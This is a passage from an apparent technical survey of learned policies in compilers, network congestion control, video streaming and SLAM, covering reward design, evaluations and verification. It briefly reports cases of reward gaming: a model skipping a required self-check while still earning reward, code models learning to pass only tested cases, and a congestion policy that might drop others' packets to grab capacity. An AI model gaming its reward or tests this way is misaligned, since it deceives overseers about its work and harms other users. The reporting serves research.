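The guarantee depends on LLVM itself being correct. Optimization passes account for a significant share of reported LLVM bugs, according to *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026). A learned policy can also make combinations of choices that the old heuristic rarely made. On the panel with Doerfert and colleagues, Aiden Grossman of UC Davis reported that training a register-allocation network on Chromium browser code had exposed several new compiler and linker bugs.

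### A language model that orders passes

Reinforcement learning for pass ordering is older than MLGO. Haj-Ali and colleagues used it in 2019 for programs that engineers turn into circuits, and the circuits performed 16% better than with -O3. A later version, *AutoPhase* (2020), raised the improvement to 28%.

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiler-R1*, gave the job to a language model. The model receives 56 statistics about a program, such as its number of branches, and proposes a sequence drawn from 124 LLVM passes plus the -Oz recipe. It can call two tools:

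- One applies a proposed sequence and returns the change in the number of IR instructions compared with -Oz.
- The other runs a guided search for a better sequence.

The model is supposed to check its proposal first and call the search only if the proposal fails to beat -Oz. If the search fails too, the model should return "-Oz". In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, the model's first proposal left 4.3% more instructions than -Oz. The search then found a sequence that left 1.9% fewer, which the model returned.

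For the warm start, the model imitated 800 worked examples of this procedure. Pan and colleagues had no correct answers for these examples either, so they looked for pairs of passes in which running one before the other helped, used the pairs to generate 100 candidate sequences for each program, and took the best candidate as the answer. The model then trained with reinforcement learning on about 19,000 practice problems. The reward combined a fixed bonus for following the procedure with an amount proportional to the share of instructions removed from the unoptimized program. Cutting 1,000 instructions to 600, for instance, counts as 0.4 before scaling.

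Neither training stage was enough alone. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only by reinforcement learning followed the procedure correctly on at most 23% of test programs, while one trained with both stages did so on 83%.

| Method | Fewer instructions than -Oz | Time per program |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler-R1, 7 billion parameters | 8.46% | 26 seconds |
| Compiler-R1, 3 billion parameters | 5.12% | 22 seconds |
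| OpenTuner, a search-based tuner | 6.09% | 200 seconds |
| CompTuner, a search-based tuner | 3.52% | 9,803 seconds |
| AutoPhase, its better version | 1.24% | 2.2 seconds |

The 7B model's lead over OpenTuner is an average over seven collections of programs. On one of them, a set of scientific benchmarks, OpenTuner removed more instructions (26.2% against 22.4%).

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the model. The 3B model sometimes skipped the check on its own proposal and went straight to the search tool. It followed the procedure on fewer than half of the programs but still removed more instructions than the 1.5B model, which followed it more often. Skipping the check lost the bonus, but the rest of the reward depended only on the final sequence. Pan and colleagues' comparison does not include a run of the search tool without a model, which would have settled the question.

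Pan and colleagues describe the task as reducing instructions "while preserving program correctness", but they report no test that the optimized programs still behave as before. They measured instruction counts and whether the model followed the procedure. Correctness depends entirely on LLVM's passes, as it does in MLGO, but compiler bugs are a greater risk here because the model can put 124 passes in orders that nobody has tried. The system falls back on -Oz if the model's output is unusable, but this doesn't protect against a valid sequence that triggers a compiler bug. A lower instruction count also doesn't necessarily make a program faster.

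*WarmTuner* (Qiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to switch optimizations on or off in GCC, a widely used compiler. The policy learns first from records of earlier tuning and then from the program at hand, with the measured speedup over -O3 as its reward. The average speedup on 30 benchmark programs was 1.73 times. A configuration that fails to compile or run scores −1, but the reward has no term for a program that runs and gives a wrong answer.

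### Heuristics that a language model writes

A trained network isn't the only possible replacement for a heuristic. *Magellan* keeps the heuristic as ordinary C++ code and has a language model write it. The system uses AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent, in a loop:

1. A language model edits the part of LLVM's source code that makes the decision, leaving numerical thresholds as adjustable settings.
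2. The system recompiles LLVM with the new code, compiles a large test program and measures the result.
3. A separate tuner tries different values for the thresholds.
4. AlphaEvolve receives the scores and logs, selects promising versions and asks for new variations on them.

Nothing in this loop changes a network's parameters. The search keeps and varies good programs, so it needs no gradient at all.

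For inlining, the search took a day and a half to find a rule that made Google's search application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's hand-written heuristic did. The rule has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for the heuristic. Over more than ten production programs, it saved 8.79% on average, nearly the same as the 8.52% saved by the MLGO network then in use, which Google had trained about two years earlier.

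Speed was also harder to improve in this work. Two Gemini models started from a rule that never inlined anything, and neither found a rule that beat LLVM's. The newer model beat LLVM's rule only when it started from the older model's best attempt, and then by 0.61%.

The main advantage of such a rule over a network is that engineers can read it. The size rule, for example, strongly favours inlining functions with a single caller, because both the call and the original function then disappear. *Magellan* warns that a short rule isn't necessarily maintainable, and that a rule with several goals might not stay short.

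As in MLGO, LLVM checks whether inlining is legal before it applies *Magellan*'s new rule. This separation is slightly weaker than MLGO's in one respect, because a network can only return a number, while C++ code inside the compiler can access the compiler's own data and could in principle alter it. Someone should therefore read the 143 lines before shipping them, which is at least feasible.

Google's *AI-PROPELLER* (Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) later used the method to decide where in memory to place each piece of a program, and made already heavily optimized programs 0.23% to 1.6% faster. A rule developed on the Clang compiler also worked for two database programs but gave no gain on Google Search, which needed its own version. LLVM's *Toward Evolvable Compilers* (2025), a conference talk, announced plans to contribute heuristics from AlphaEvolve to LLVM and to XLA, a compiler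 for machine-learning programs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) credited the agent with ideas for compiler strategies that reduced the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%.

### Models that rewrite the program

Language models can also write the optimized program themselves. MLGO's guarantee then no longer applies, because the model may produce any code, including code that computes something different from the original program.

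*Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues, 2026) shows what this freedom can achieve. In one example, a program counts the 1s in the binary forms of all the numbers from 1 to k, checking each number bit by bit. A language model recognized the inner loop as bit counting and replaced it with a single operation that many processors have built in. LLVM doesn't make that replacement on its own, but after the model did, LLVM could rearrange the code to count the bits of eight numbers per iteration. Across a standard set of C programs, the system of several cooperating models produced code that ran on average 1.25 times as fast as code compiled with -O3.

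They also report that language models get such rewrites wrong between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. As a safeguard, they have another language model write a set of tests, and they count a rewrite as correct if it passes them all.

Tests can miss errors on inputs they don't cover. The risk grows when a model is rewarded for passing the tests, because training can then favour code that handles only the tested cases. This happened with some models that write code for graphics processors.

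### Checking each rewrite

One alternative is *translation validation*, in which a separate program compares the code before and after each change. The standard tool for LLVM is Alive2. As *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) explains, Alive2 checks that the new code gives the same result on every input for which the old code was defined, and that it adds no undefined behaviour. Alive2 accepts replacing the integer division x / x with 1, because the two can differ only at x = 0, where the original was undefined. It rejects the reverse change, because the new code would be undefined at x = 0.

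*Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) builds this check into the optimizer. A language model proposes a rewrite of the IR, and the system uses it only if Alive2 accepts it. Otherwise the model tries again with Alive2's diagnosis of the error. A wrong proposal only takes extra time, so the model doesn't have to be reliable.

Alive2 checks loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so with a limit of eight, it would pass a rewrite that goes wrong on the ninth. It also fails to confirm many rewrites. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of the test programs in one project on speeding up loops. Another project added a language model as a judge alongside a conventional checker and had a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

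Ye and colleagues' solution is to require the agent to prove that its faster function gives the same output as the original on every possible input. Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verifies the proof. In one task, the original function finds the longest increasing run of values in a list, with gaps allowed, by trying every combination. The agent's version stores intermediate results in a table instead, and the proof shows that the two functions agree on every list. The original code serves as the specification, so no one has to write a separate one. The agent can see the inputs on which the evaluators will measure speed and may tune its code to run fastest on them, but its answers must still be correct on all other inputs.

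Agents produced faster versions of 156 of the 189 test functions and proved them correct. The median speedup was about 12%, though a few were much larger. Ye and colleagues then had agents translate 17 real applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean and optimize them. The agents proved 92 rewrites correct. Of 51 usage scenarios, 47 ran faster, and the average speedup across all 51 was about 12%.

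The proofs don't cover input and output or calls into code outside Lean. They also compare each rewrite with the Lean translation, which Ye and colleagues checked against the original program by testing, so translation errors could remain. Moving to Lean may also slow the code. Only 15 of the optimized functions ran faster than their counterparts in the original languages.

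## Network protocols run by trained policies

Each decision in a network protocol acts on traffic that is already moving, so engineers cannot test it beforehand the way they can test a compiled program before anyone runs it. Researchers have trained policies to decide how fast a computer should send data and which quality of video a player should fetch next.

### Acting on a network the sender can't see

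Computers send data in small units called packets. If packets reach a link faster than it can forward them, they wait in a queue, and once the queue is full the link drops new arrivals. *Congestion control* is the task of finding a sending rate high enough to use the link's capacity but low enough to avoid excessive delay and loss.

The sender has no direct information about the link's capacity, the length of the queue or how many other senders share the link. The receiver acknowledges each packet that arrives, and the sender can use these acknowledgements to work out how long packets take and how many are lost.

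TCP Cubic, the default congestion control method in Linux, cuts its sending rate after any loss, which is a mistake when the loss isn't caused by congestion, such as when a phone switches between base stations. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, argued that a trained policy could distinguish congestion losses from random ones, because only congestion losses rise with the sending rate. When a link dropped 1% of packets at random, their policy kept it well used, while Cubic left much of its capacity idle.

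In *adaptive video streaming*, a service cuts each video into chunks a few seconds long and stores every chunk at several qualities. The player downloads chunks into a buffer while it plays earlier ones. Higher-quality chunks take longer to download, and the video stalls if the buffer runs empty.

In both cases the computer network is a black box that returns measurements but no gradient. Each action also changes the conditions for the next one. A burst of packets fills a queue that delays later packets, and downloading a large video chunk drains the playback buffer. When Jay and colleagues trained a policy to maximize only its immediate reward, it learned nothing useful.

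### Aurora and the sending rate

Jay and colleagues' system, Aurora, divides time into short intervals and sets one sending rate for each. The policy receives three numbers about each recent interval:

- how quickly the delay is rising or falling
- the average delay divided by the lowest average delay seen so far on the connection
- the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged

With a history of ten intervals, that makes 30 numbers. They are trends and ratios because absolute values, such as a delay in milliseconds, differ too much from one link to another. The network's output, a, changes the previous rate:

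new rate = old rate × (1 + 0.025a) if a is zero or more

new rate = old rate ÷ (1 − 0.025a) if a is negative

An output of 1 raises a rate of 200 packets per second to 205, and an output of −1 lowers it to about 195. The reward for an interval is

10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

where throughput is in packets per second, latency is the delay in seconds and loss is the share of packets that go missing.

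Suppose a link can carry 300 packets per second, with a minimum delay of 0.1 seconds. A cautious policy delivers 290 packets per second with no queue and no loss. Its reward is 2,900 − 100 − 0 = 2,800. Another policy keeps a queue so the link is never idle. It delivers 300 packets per second, but the delay rises to 0.3 seconds and 1% of packets are lost, so its reward is 3,000 − 300 − 20 = 2,680. Training would favour the cautious policy.

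If the weight on latency is reduced from 1,000 to 100, the cautious policy scores 2,890 and the one that keeps a queue scores 2,950, so training would favour keeping a queue. That might suit someone transferring a large file, but it would be worse for a video call. No single setting suits every application, so choosing the weights means deciding whose needs matter.

Aurora trained with PPO, the method used for MLGO's inlining network, in a simulator with one sender and link speeds of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second (Mbps). In tests, it used nearly all the capacity of links from 1 to 128 Mbps. On a link whose capacity kept changing, it nearly matched the throughput of BBR, a hand-written method that estimates the link's capacity, and caused less delay. It did badly when the link's delay was only 1 millisecond, because handling real packets added about a millisecond of noise that the simulator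 left out.

Aurora changes its sending rate in small steps, but about 28 maximum increases in a row would double the rate. It has no separate cap like MLGO's hard limit on program growth, so avoiding excessive rates depends on what the policy learned.

### Pensieve and the next piece of video

In *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) trained a policy to choose the quality of each chunk of a streamed video. Their test video came in six versions, from 0.3 to 4.3 Mbps. The policy receives the download speeds and times of the last eight chunks, the sizes of the next chunk's versions, the amount of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left and the last quality chosen. It returns a probability of choosing each version.

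In the simplest form of the reward, each chunk scores

bitrate in Mbps − 4.3 × seconds stalled − size of the change in bitrate

If the last chunk was at 1.85 Mbps, staying there scores 1.85. Moving up to 2.85 Mbps also scores 1.85, because the change carries a penalty of 1. The move raises the total score only if the player can stay at the higher quality. If the move causes a half-second stall, the score falls to −0.30.

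When Mao and colleagues changed the reward to give high scores only to high-definition video, the policy changed its strategy. It fetched the lowest quality until the buffer had grown, then switched to high definition and held it for nearly 80 seconds. A conventional planner that looked five chunks ahead didn't find this strategy.

Pensieve learned by a policy-gradient method in a simulator that calculated download times from recorded network speeds. The simulator could play through 100 hours of video in ten minutes. In Mao and colleagues' tests, Pensieve's average reward, a measure of viewing quality, was 12% to 25% higher than that of the best existing method.

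A bad choice by Pensieve gives the viewer a blurry picture or a stall. It affects other network users less, because Pensieve only picks which video chunk to request and TCP's congestion control still sets how fast the data travels.

### The Puffer trial

Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, tested Pensieve on the public through Puffer, a free website they built that streams live television. They randomly assigned each visit to one of several methods without telling viewers which. The main experiment ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams to 54,612 internet addresses, or 13.1 years of video.

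| Method | How it chooses chunks | Time stalled | Picture quality | Average time on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Planner with a neural network's predictions | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 33.6 min |
| MPC-HM | Planner with a simple speed estimate | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 30.8 min |
| BBA | Simple rule based on the buffer | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 32.1 min |
| Pensieve | Reinforcement-learning policy | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 31.6 min |
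| RobustMPC-HM | Planner with a cautious speed estimate | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 31.0 min |

Pensieve did not beat BBA, a much simpler method that raises the picture quality as the buffer fills. Pensieve's picture quality was lower, and although it stalled slightly less, the difference was within the margin of error.

The comparison was not entirely even, because Pensieve had been trained to raise the bitrate, while the other four methods used a direct measure of picture quality. But even on bitrate, Pensieve came second to BBA. Puffer ran from a single university server, so other services might get different results.

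Fugu, which Yan and colleagues designed, uses a neural network for the narrower job of predicting how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive. A conventional planner chooses the chunk using these predictions. The actual time is known seconds later, so every download supplies a labelled example for ordinary supervised learning on Puffer's own traffic.

A version of Fugu trained on an imitation of the network performed far worse with real viewers than any other method, so the problem with training on an imitation was not specific to reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues also retrained Pensieve on network speeds recorded from Puffer, which helped somewhat but still left it behind BBA and Fugu. A recording of past speeds can't show how the network would have responded to different choices. On a real connection, for example, download speed depends partly on chunk size.

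Training Pensieve on live viewers would avoid the simulator, but the training signal would be noisy. Only 4% of streams stalled, and even a year of video for each method wasn't enough to detect a 20% difference in stalling. Training with the score-function estimator requires detecting the effects of much smaller changes.

Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019), in an earlier version of the Puffer paper, mention a Facebook test of a policy similar to Pensieve. Across 30 million streams, the policy raised the average bitrate by 1.6% with no detectable change in stalling. Reinforcement learning can therefore help real viewers, but the gain was much smaller than results from simulator-trained policies had suggested.

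### When one sender's reward is another's loss

A bad sending rate almost immediately delays or drops the packets of strangers who had no part in choosing the policy, whereas a bad inlining decision makes one program larger.

The reward can even encourage this. Suppose Aurora and another sender share the 300-packet link from the earlier example. If each sends 150 packets per second with a delay of 0.15 seconds and no loss, Aurora's reward is 1,500 − 150 = 1,350. Suppose Aurora then sends faster, and the other sender slows down in response to the lost packets. Aurora now delivers 240 packets per second, with a delay of 0.4 seconds and 10% loss, for a reward of 2,400 − 400 − 200 = 1,800. The other sender has dropped from 150 packets per second to 60, but Aurora's reward doesn't include the other sender's throughput.

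Jay and colleagues warned that a policy trained alongside TCP might learn to cause packet loss on purpose, to make TCP back off and free up capacity. Aurora trained alone, so it had no chance to learn this, but it also never learned to share capacity with other traffic.

Raising the penalty for loss is one possible remedy. With a weight of 8,000 instead of 2,000, the aggressive choice in the example scores 1,200, less than the 1,350 for sharing equally. Mbrice and Liu (2026) tried this in *Fair-Aurora*, a student project that used a simplified simulator. The original Aurora took 9.5 times as much throughput as a competing Cubic sender, and the higher weight reduced the ratio to 5.2.

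These ratios overstate the harm, because Cubic would have left much of the capacity unused anyway. Compared with having the link to itself, Cubic lost an average of 24% of its throughput to the original Aurora and 12% to the modified one.

Mbrice and Liu also tried penalizing Aurora directly for taking more than its estimated fair share. Against Cubic, this worsened the imbalance to 13 to 1. Between two Aurora senders, the strongest penalty they tried made sharing much less equal than milder ones did. They suspect that the policy learned to take capacity early, before the second sender joined and the penalty applied.

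Aurora senders can also disrupt each other. In simulations in *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021), two of them never settled into stable rates. In *Astraea*, Liao, Tian and colleagues blame such problems on rewards that don't measure fairness or stability. Their system, Astraea, includes fairness in the reward and trains several senders together.

The broadest comparison is *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, by Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025). They ran 6,270 data flows over an emulated network, using three systems trained by reinforcement learning (Orca, Sage and Astraea) and two designed by people (Cubic and the latest version of BBR). They left out Aurora because it had performed poorly against competing traffic in their earlier study.

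Astraea shared capacity very evenly with other Astraea senders when delays were within its training range of 10 to 140 milliseconds. Fairness declined when both senders had longer delays. Astraea's original tests showed even greater fairness, possibly because the test network was itself configured to divide capacity evenly.

How these systems shared a link with Cubic depended on the length of the link's queue. With a short queue, Orca took almost all the capacity, in some runs nearly 100 times as much as the average Cubic sender. With a long queue, Astraea often left most of the capacity to Cubic. At a middle queue length, Orca shared fairly if Cubic started first but dominated if Orca started first.

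Hand-written algorithms can also be unfair. BBR, for example, dominated Cubic on short and medium queues. But engineers can trace BBR's behaviour to particular rules, whereas Mazilu and colleagues could offer only plausible explanations for a trained policy's behaviour.

The learned systems also struggled when the link's capacity and minimum delay changed every ten seconds. Astraea achieved less than half of the best possible throughput, while Cubic did best. Astraea and Orca compare the current delay with the lowest they have measured, so they treat the extra delay from a longer route as congestion. Neither system's training included connections whose minimum delay changed.

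### Fallback rules and proofs

One safeguard is to return to an ordinary protocol when conditions look unfamiliar. Jay and colleagues suggested this for Aurora but did not build it. Unfamiliar conditions are hard to recognize in time because the sender sees so little of the network.

Other designs limit the policy all the time. Mazilu and colleagues describe several:

- **Mutant** lets a policy choose only among existing congestion-control methods.
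- **ORC** runs alongside BBR, which keeps the policy from trying actions that could do worse than BBR alone.
- **Jury** has the network propose a range of rate changes, and a separate calculation picks one using an estimate of how much of the link the sender already occupies.

Combining a policy with a conventional method doesn't guarantee fairness, though. Orca, which uses Cubic to adjust its rate between the policy's decisions, was still among the most unfair systems in the tests. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds hand-written rules during training to try to stop Aurora from raising its rate continuously and becoming a "bandwidth hog".

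*Formal verification* can check a policy on a whole range of inputs at once. An engineer states a rule, such as "if delay and loss are both high, lower the rate", and a solver either finds an input for which the policy breaks the rule or proves that none exists.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies this approach to a version of Aurora with 48 neurons in its hidden layer, each of which outputs either zero or its input unchanged. Once the solver fixes which neurons output zero, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. There are 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, possible combinations, so the solver must rule out large groups of them at once. The method also looks for patterns in the failures to describe the poor network conditions in which Aurora doesn't slow down.

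The proofs apply only to the network that the solver examined, which had a different structure from the one in Jay and colleagues' paper. A rule about one sender's next step also doesn't guarantee that several senders will share a link fairly, because fairness depends on how they react to each other over time. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) covers conditions outside Aurora's training, which had mostly involved light congestion.

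Work on such guarantees continued in 2026 with *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* and *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, which proposes a framework for certifying network controllers. In October 2025, Mazilu and colleagues wrote that learned congestion control was still "in its early days" and needed substantial research before it would be ready for real networks.

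## SLAM systems steered and tuned by a policy

A robot exploring an unfamiliar building needs a map to work out where it is, but it can only add to the map if it has a good estimate of its position. SLAM systems estimate the map and the position together from the same sensor data, usually camera images and often readings from motion sensors.

### From images to a map

A typical system finds distinctive points in each image, such as the corners of a door frame, and matches them with points in earlier images. It discards matches that don't fit the rest and calculates how the camera moved. Researchers call this part *visual odometry* when it runs on its own.

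Small errors add up. If the estimated heading is off by one degree, the estimated position after a 50-metre corridor is almost 90 centimetres to one side of the true one. A full SLAM system corrects this drift through *loop closure*. When it recognizes a place from earlier in the journey, it links its current position to the earlier one and adjusts the whole path to fit.

Several of these steps are all-or-nothing choices with no useful gradient, like the compiler's inlining choice. The system either matches two points or doesn't. It rejects any match with an error above a threshold, and it chooses which images to keep for its map. Too few of these *keyframes* leave gaps, and too many slow the system down.

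A network can control a SLAM system by choosing where the robot goes, which determines the sensor data the system receives, or by choosing the system's internal settings while it runs.

### Choosing where the robot goes

Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Explore using Active Neural SLAM*, combined learned and conventional parts in a system that explores buildings:

1. Two networks, trained on correct answers from a simulator, turn camera images and motion readings into a floor plan and an estimate of the robot's position.
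2. A "global" policy looks at the floor plan and picks a distant goal.
3. A conventional planner computes the shortest path to that goal and marks a point 25 centimetres along it.
4. A "local" policy, trained by imitation, moves the robot towards that point by going forward or turning.

Only the global policy learned by reinforcement learning. Its reward was the increase in the area explored.

In 14 simulated scenes that the system hadn't trained on, it explored 94.8% of the area on average. The best of four networks trained to go straight from images to movements explored 78.9% with the same amount of practice. Chaplot and colleagues also replaced or removed individual parts:

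| Version | All scenes | Large scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94.8% | 86.2% |
| No local policy, robot follows the planner directly | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Hand-written rule picks the distant goals | 92.5% | 78.2% |
| No learned correction of the robot's position | 91.6% | 77.1% |

The system stayed well ahead of the other networks even when a hand-written rule chose its goals, so most of its lead comes from dividing up the task. The learned global policy helped mainly in large scenes, where the rule spent a lot of time on corners and gaps behind furniture.

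A bad goal mostly wastes time, because the planner still steers around obstacles on the map. The local policy can correct some mapping errors, such as a carpet mapped as an obstacle. Chaplot and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, which explored the living area of an apartment.

In *MA-SLAM* (2025), a policy chooses the next waypoint while Gmapping, a conventional program, builds the map. The policy is rewarded for the area explored, but not for the accuracy of the map. It gets no reward for returning to a known place, although conventional SLAM systems rely on such returns to close loops and correct drift. *Massive Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active SLAM* (2026) also rewards reducing uncertainty, and it encourages exploration most directly when uncertainty is low.

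General-purpose AI models can also use a SLAM map without special training. In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), five models followed written directions through simulated buildings. When they could choose how to move, adding a map raised the success rate of all five but also increased the number of model calls, the time and the cost.

### Choosing the system's settings

Experts can spend weeks tuning visual odometry for a particular setting. Messikommer, Cioffi and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Visual Odometry*, left the software's geometry unchanged and trained a policy to make one or two of its decisions for every image:

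- whether to keep the image as a keyframe
- how finely to divide the image into a grid, in which each cell can supply at most one point to track (only for SVO, one of the programs they tested)

The software returns the positions and estimated depths of the points it is tracking, along with the camera's position relative to earlier keyframes. The policy never sees the image itself, which makes the difference between simulated and real images less of a problem. The reward for each image is

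0.01 × max(−1, 0.2 − error) − 0.005 if the image becomes a keyframe

where the error is the distance between the estimated and true positions, after lining up the last few estimates with the true path. Adding a keyframe costs as much as half a metre of error in one image. All errors above 1.2 metres count the same, so a single hopeless image can't dominate training.

The policy trained with PPO on about 280,000 synthetic images from the TartanAir dataset. Recordings are more suitable here than they were for video streaming, because choosing a different keyframe doesn't change what the camera saw. That would not be true on a robot that steered by its own estimated position.

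Some recordings are much harder than others, so a large error doesn't necessarily mean that the policy chose badly. To separate bad choices from hard recordings, Messikommer and colleagues gave the true positions, including future ones, to the network that supplies the baseline. This is harmless because that network is used only during training.

They compared the policy with hand-written rules whose settings they had tuned on the test datasets themselves, which makes the rules strong rivals.

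| Program | Test recordings | Average error with rules | Average error with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSO | Drone | 0.594 m | 0.483 m |
| SVO | Drone | Lost track in one of 11 | 0.696 m, completed all 11 |
| SVO | Hand-held camera | 0.471 m | 0.422 m |
| ORB-SLAM3 without loop closure | Drone | 0.573 m | 0.475 m |
| ORB-SLAM3 without loop closure | Hand-held camera | 0.302 m | 0.215 m |

With the policy, DSO's average error fell by 19%, but in one drone recording its error rose from 0.26 to 1.19 metres. In these tests, the programs started with a map built from the true camera positions. Without that map, DSO with the policy had an average error of 0.320 metres on the drone recordings, compared with 0.105 metres for DPVO, a system that tracks points with a neural network. The policy also performed poorly on kinds of motion missing from its training, especially when the camera stood still.

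*Online Adaptation of Visual Odometry Frontends with Image-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nascivera, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a later policy from the same Zurich laboratory that also receives the image. The policy sets three numbers: how distinctive a point must be, how large an area around it to compare between images, and how much error to allow before rejecting a match. A reward based only on average tracking accuracy would have favoured tracking a few easy points, so the reward also penalises having too few reliable ones. Calculating the reward requires the true movement of every tracked point, so the policy has to be trained in simulation.

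On three sets of real recordings, position error was 4% to 9% lower with the policy than with the best fixed settings found by optimizing the same reward, and the software ran in less than half the time. But error was 3% to 12% higher with the policy than with settings that experts had tuned for each dataset, and the policy saved no time over those settings. The policy was more robust on drone-racing footage, where the number of tracked points fell below 20 in 400 images, compared with 4,990 images with the experts' settings. Such a policy is therefore most useful where nobody has tuned the software for the conditions.

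The same method works when the tool is a neural network. Dai, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Keyframe-Based Feed-Forward Visual Odometry*, trained a policy to choose keyframes for VGGT, a large network that estimates camera positions directly from a set of images. They treated VGGT as a black box because engineers' usual geometric rules don't match how it works internally. Compared with keeping every image, the policy reduced the average error by 20% on hand-held recordings and 8% on drone recordings, but only 1% on driving recordings.

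*Dual-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive and Cost-Aware Visual-Inertial Odometry* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses one policy to decide when to run visual odometry and another to decide how much weight to give it relative to the motion sensors. The system ran up to 1.77 times as fast as earlier GPU-based systems and had a lower average error than any of them.

### Letting gradients through

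Researchers can make the SLAM system itself differentiable instead of training a policy by trial and error. *gradSLAM* (Krishna Murthy, Saryazdi and colleagues, 2019) rebuilds three mapping programs this way. A standard optimizer takes a trial step, keeps it if the error falls and otherwise goes back. *gradSLAM* replaces that yes-or-no decision with an S-shaped curve. It also lets each measurement affect several nearby parts of the map instead of one.

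On parts of one synthetic living-room recording, the rebuilt PointFusion was almost exactly as accurate as the original (0.0072 against 0.0071 metres of error). The rebuilt KinectFusion was somewhat less accurate than the original (0.016 against 0.013), and its maps contained some noise from the smoothing. In return, errors in the map can be traced back to individual pixels. When Krishna Murthy and colleagues covered a small patch of an input image, the gradients showed which pixels caused the resulting hole in the map. The method uses a lot of memory, so they could reconstruct only parts of some larger scenes.

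A second approach keeps the conventional optimizer and trains a network to work with it. *iSLAM* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2023) sets this up as two nested optimization problems. The inner one adjusts the robot's path to make the measurements agree as well as possible, and the outer one adjusts the network to reduce the disagreement that remains. *Imperative Learning* (2024) presents the method as one case of a general framework.

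Suppose the network estimates from images that the robot moved f = 1.4 metres, while the motion sensors indicate 1 metre. The optimizer picks the distance p that minimizes

L = (p − f)² + (p − 1)²

L is smallest at p = 1.2, where it equals 0.08. Training uses the derivative of L with respect to f, which affects L both directly and through p. At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to p is zero, so the effect through p can be ignored, which avoids differentiating through every step of the optimizer. The direct effect is −2(p − f) = 0.4, so gradient descent lowers f towards 1. Fu and colleagues found this shortcut 1.5 times as fast as differentiating through all the steps, with no visible loss of accuracy.

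The calculation never uses the true distance. If the robot really moved 1.4 metres and the motion sensors were wrong, training would make a correct network worse. The method relies on the two kinds of sensor making different mistakes, so that each can correct the other on average.

In Fu and colleagues' tests, the visual network's error fell by 22% on average, and the error of the final path fell by about 10%. After the network trained on half of a set of driving recordings, its error on the other half was 14% to 43% lower. The network could therefore keep adapting while a robot works. But it started from a version that other researchers had trained with true positions, so the method reduced the need for labelled data but did not remove it.

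| | Learned settings | Differentiable rebuild | Nested optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Messikommer and colleagues | Krishna Murthy and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
| Training data | Images with true positions | A reference to measure map errors against | Unlabelled data from two kinds of sensor, plus a trained network |
| Accuracy | Average error 10% to 29% lower than with rules | Mostly close to the original programs | Visual network's error 22% lower than before |
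| Inspection | Choices are easy to log, but the reasons are hidden | Map errors lead back to pixels | Sensor disagreements are visible, but the network is opaque |

The accuracy figures can't be used to rank the methods, because they measure improvements over different starting points. Even the same network can score differently in different papers. TartanVO's average error on the drone recordings is 0.680 metres in Messikommer and colleagues' comparison and 0.869 metres in Fu and colleagues'.

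### Errors that nobody can see in use

During training, researchers know the robot's true position from a simulator or a motion-capture system, but a robot in use usually has only its own estimate. Anyone can measure a compiled program, and a sender soon learns which packets arrived, but a SLAM map can be internally consistent and still be wrong.

False loop closures are the clearest example of overconfidence. Two floors of a car park may look almost identical. If the system mistakes one for the other, it bends its estimated path to make them meet. It may then report more confidence, because it counts the false link as extra evidence. *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (Sansoni and Tosetti, 2026) argues that standard tests often miss this kind of overconfidence. Early SLAM systems tracked the uncertainty of every estimate, but since about 2012 researchers have mostly ranked systems by their final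 position error on standard recordings, which doesn't show whether a system can detect its own errors.

*S^3* (2026) measured the damage by feeding a SLAM system one false loop closure. The system's check accepted it with the same confidence as a real one. The position error rose from 8.3 to 16.5 centimetres for the rest of the recording, and the correct closures that came later didn't repair it.

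In a real multi-storey garage, ORB-SLAM3 accepted 10 false loop closures, while the system in *HuMemSLAM* (2026) accepted one. ORB-SLAM3 made 43 more closures in total but had a larger position error, so the number of closures is a poor measure of map quality. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), designers would often rather miss some real closures than accept doubtful ones. Kimera, the SLAM program used in *Illumination-Robust Localization around Unknown Space Objects using Multispectral Image Fusion* (2025), removes closures that conflict with its motion estimate.

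In these tests, the SLAM software chose the loop closures, not a trained policy. Messikommer and colleagues had to remove loop closure from ORB-SLAM3 to make it work with their policy. But a policy that picks keyframes or rejects matches has the same blind spot. It can't change the geometry code, which limits the harm, but it can leave that code with too little good data. Once the policy is deployed, there is no reward available to reveal the mistake.

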